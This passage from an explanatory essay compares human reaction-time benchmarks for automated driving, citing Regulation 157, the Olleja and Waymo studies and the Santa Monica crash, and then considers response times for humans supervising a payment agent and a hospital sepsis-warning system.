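| 1.15 | Begins to brake | 13.5 |
| 1.75 | Reaches full braking, 7.6 metres per second squared | 8.0 |
| 2.8 | Has slowed to the other vehicle's speed | 4.0 |

The simulated driver brakes only if the car would otherwise reach the other vehicle in less than 2 seconds, as it would here. At the same speeds but with an initial gap of less than about 21 metres, the simulated driver would crash, so by this measure the crash would be unpreventable.

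The second simulated driver anticipates more. It predicts whether the two vehicles are on a collision course and brakes gently at first, then harder as the danger grows.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both simulated drivers against real people. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, removed the real driver's braking from the data and let each simulated driver respond instead. In 24 of the 38 cases, the vehicles would have collided if nobody had reacted.

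| | Simpler driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical start of braking, compared with the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The real drivers avoided a crash every time, partly because the study used near-crashes. But only 3 of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes, so excluding them can't have made the drivers look much better. The sample also excluded distracted drivers, which is right for a test of careful drivers, but two-thirds of those included were under 35, and the researchers suspect that the group was no more careful than average.

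The simpler simulated driver crashed when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. Its delay is 1.15 seconds however urgent the situation is. A vehicle drifting at 1 metre per second is about 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane when the simulated driver brakes. At 2 metres per second it is 2.7 metres away, and more than half of it has already crossed the line if the lane is 3.5 metres wide.

A system that only matched the simpler driver could therefore crash where ordinary people would not. The anticipating driver, by contrast, sometimes brakes for a small sideways movement that most people would ignore, and so might avoid a crash that no real driver could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both need substantial improvement if they are to remain in the regulation. The study covered only cut-ins, so the simulated drivers may do better or worse when a vehicle ahead brakes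 suddenly.

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, acknowledge that real people can't do this, because they always look away some of the time. The faster evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected, the sooner the simulated driver reacts.

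In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues studied fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 36 cases, the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake and had some chance of avoiding the crash.

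Driving sensibly beforehand, for example by keeping to the speed limit or slowing when another car edged forward, was enough to prevent 20 of the 36 crashes. The other 16 required emergency braking or steering, and the researchers reran these with the always-attentive driver taking over at that point.

| In the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | Always-attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
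| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The software did better mainly because it responded earlier. The simulated driver failed to prevent six crashes, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or steer before impact.

All the researchers worked for Waymo, which also built the software, the simulated driver and the simulator. Some of their choices worked against the company, such as assuming slow processing times for its software. Still, the difference is only two crashes, and 16 cases from one city can't show how the system would do elsewhere.

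The comparison also covers only the last moments. The simulated driver inherits the speed and position that Waymo's software has chosen, so the test cannot show whether a careful person would have got into the emergency. This became a public argument after one of Waymo's cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had run into the road from between stopped cars and reported minor injuries.

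According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car was traveling at about 17 mph (27 km/h) before it braked and under 6 mph when it hit her. The company calculated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, objected in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier amid the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route.

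A rough calculation supports him. If the car had braked equally hard from the same spot at 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. The limit was 25 mph where she was hit, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. Waymo's claim about reaction speed may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the car drove carefully enough. Federal investigators have not yet reached a conclusion.

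Counting crashes over many miles avoids this problem, because it covers everything the car does. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles. This is strong evidence that the taxis are safer than the general public on mapped city streets, but it does not show that they are safer than competent and careful drivers, who also crash less than the general public.

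### Should a machine get the same allowance for surprise?

The 1.15-second delay in Regulation 157 allows for human reactions, but a machine might react faster. Suppose a computer also needs 0.4 seconds to tell a lane change from a wobble, but then starts braking after 0.1 seconds instead of 0.75. In the example above, it could avoid the crash with a gap of 14.5 metres, whereas the simulated person needs 21. A rule that holds the machine to the human standard would excuse crashes at gaps between 14.5 and 21 metres, even though the machine could have avoided them.

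*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing traffic rules in computer code, argues that people can reasonably expect an automated vehicle to be as safe as a human doing the same task, and that negligence should be central to judging manufacturers and programmers. A common standard for human drivers and automated vehicles is workable because courts have long experience of deciding what a reasonable driver would have done. It is also arguably fair, since a pedestrian can expect the same care from every car without knowing who or what is driving.

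Asking for much more could also lead to more deaths if it kept a useful system off the road. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, which found that society would benefit overall from introducing slightly safer cars early instead of waiting for much safer ones.

The argument against the allowance is that it exists because of human limits that computers don't share. People need time to move a foot, and the emergency doctrine excuses bad choices they make when frightened. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) says that automated vehicles probably perceive more than people do and have a higher standard of care. In the paper's model, the lawmaker chooses the standard, so it isn't tied to what a person can manage.

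Machines also fail in ways that people rarely do. Uber's car in Tempe, for example, never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Reacting quickly does not help if the system fails to recognise the hazard, and a test based on human reaction times will not reveal this failure if the simulated hazard is always a clearly recognisable vehicle.

Only part of the allowance is for human weakness. A vehicle that drifts 0.4 metres may be about to change lanes or may drift back, and even a faster computer would need more data to distinguish the two. Olleja and colleagues describe earlier tests in which the anticipating driver often reacted to vehicles that never left their lane. Braking for all of them would annoy passengers and could endanger the cars behind.

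So a machine should get an allowance for the time it takes to stop and for real uncertainty about what others will do, but not for slow reactions or panic. The careful driver then sets a minimum standard, and the machine needs separate tests for mistakes that no careful driver would make. Regulation 157 already partly takes this approach. Its drafters expected automated systems to prevent some crashes that people could not, and the text requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. That requirement is harder to enforce than a comparison with a simulated driver, because an inspector first has to work out what the machine could have done.

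### Why drivers respond faster than supervisors

The simulated driver in Regulation 157 starts to brake after 1.15 seconds. The average driver in the takeover experiments took 2.72 seconds to respond to an alarm. At 100 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in those extra 1.57 seconds. The difference is larger if the real drivers in the near-crashes are a better guide to attentive driving, because they usually braked before the simulated driver did.

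A person who is driving has done much of the preparation before a hazard appears. They know that there is a slow vehicle in the next lane and whether anyone is close behind. Their hands are on the wheel and a foot is near the brake. A fallback user has to take in the traffic and get to the controls after the alarm, while also putting down whatever they were holding.

Research on surprise helps explain why knowing the scene saves so much time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats a road user's response as a change of belief. The driver expects the other vehicle to stay in its lane and reacts once enough evidence contradicts this. Someone who has not been watching has no such expectation, so when they see a vehicle at an angle in front of them, they must first work out what it is doing.

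A supervisor also misses the chance to prevent the emergency. In the Chandler study, sensible driving beforehand prevented more crashes than emergency manoeuvres did. A driver can slow down near a busy school, but a fallback user who takes over after the alarm starts at whatever speed the system had set.

Regulation 157 normally gives a fallback user at least 10 seconds to respond, which in effect allows for the difference between reacting in ordinary driving and responding to a handover. A designer who used a reaction time from a study of ordinary driving as a handover deadline would wrongly ignore that difference.

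### From cars to other systems

Takeover times in cars depend on several features of driving that other systems may lack. Two invented examples show how much this matters. In one, a software agent pays a company's suppliers. In the other, a hospital system monitors patients' records and warns a doctor when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| | Car | Payment agent | Sepsis warning |
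|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar control | Brake and steering wheel | A stop button, but no standard way to repair mistakes | Familiar tests and drugs, but no single first action |
| Visible hazard | Usually on the road ahead | An invoice that may look normal | Symptoms that other illnesses share |
| Safe state | Usually a controlled stop | Usually a pause | None, as an untreated patient may get worse |
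| One machine per person | Yes, for a private owner | Often several agents | One doctor for many patients |
| Harm starts at a clear moment | Usually the impact | The payment, though people may notice much later | No, it develops over hours |

Drivers brake almost without thinking, and the company's accountant can press a stop button just as quickly. But the accountant and the doctor still have work to do after answering an alarm. If the agent has already paid a fraudster, the accountant has to phone the bank, and few accountants have practised doing this in a hurry. The doctor has practised treating infections but must choose between examining the patient, ordering blood tests and giving antibiotics immediately.

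The hazard is also harder for the accountant and the doctor to recognise. A driver who looks up can usually recognise a stationary lorry in a moment. A fraudulent invoice may differ from a real one only in the account number, and the accountant may have to ring the supplier to check it. The doctor has to go to the bedside, because a fast pulse and a fever have many causes.

The agent is easier to put into a safe state than a car is. If it pauses, some suppliers get their money a day late, which does little harm. The hospital system has no safe state, because switching it off does not stop a patient's illness, and treating every patient who triggers an alarm would give many of them drugs they don't need.

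The number of machines matters because the person overseeing them has to divide their attention among the alarms. Suppose the hospital system raises 12 alarms in a night, 2 of them correct, and the doctor spends 15 minutes on each, or 3 hours of the shift in total. A patient whose alarm comes just after another waits at least 15 minutes, however quickly the doctor reacts. Driving itself is moving away from one machine per person. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo employee in Michigan, about 3,000 km away, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

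The law may make this harder for supervisors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that as a profession adopts a tool, the standard of care moves towards what the tool can do, while the duty stays with a human "whose span of control is limited". If so, courts may come to expect the doctor to have read every alarm, even though the doctor can't deal with any more alarms in a night than before.

It can also be hard to say when the time starts. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* notes that even real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment to measure a response from, and Regulation 157 has to set one with a threshold of 0.375 metres. The payment agent's log shows exactly when the money left, but the company may not learn that the payment was wrong until the real supplier complains a month later. The patient may have been getting worse for hours before the alarm, so even a prompt response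 to it could be too late.

The payment agent therefore has little in common with a car except a safe state, and the hospital system has almost nothing in common with one. Other industries offer better models for both. The agent resembles a trading firm's software, so the company could automatically hold any payment to a new account until someone has checked it. The hospital could follow the nuclear plants' method by timing every step, including the walk to the bedside, and adding extra time for nights when two patients need help at once.

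### What still carries over

The figures in seconds don't transfer to these systems, but some of the patterns behind them do. Response times are likely to be skewed wherever people can be busy, absent or asleep, and the longest delays can be far longer with software than in a car. Suppose an accountant answers 99 of the agent's requests in a minute each and one after a weekend, 60 hours later. The mean response time is 37 minutes, although no response took close to that long.

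People also stop paying attention to other systems that rarely need them. The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited was not about driving, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A doctor whose last ten alarms were false will probably respond more slowly to the next one.

Finally, every system that waits for a person needs a default action in case that person doesn't respond in time. The agent can stay paused. The hospital system cannot make the patient safe by itself, so if the doctor hasn't responded after a set time, it has to call a second one. The hospital then has to make sure that the second doctor isn't busy with other alarms that night.
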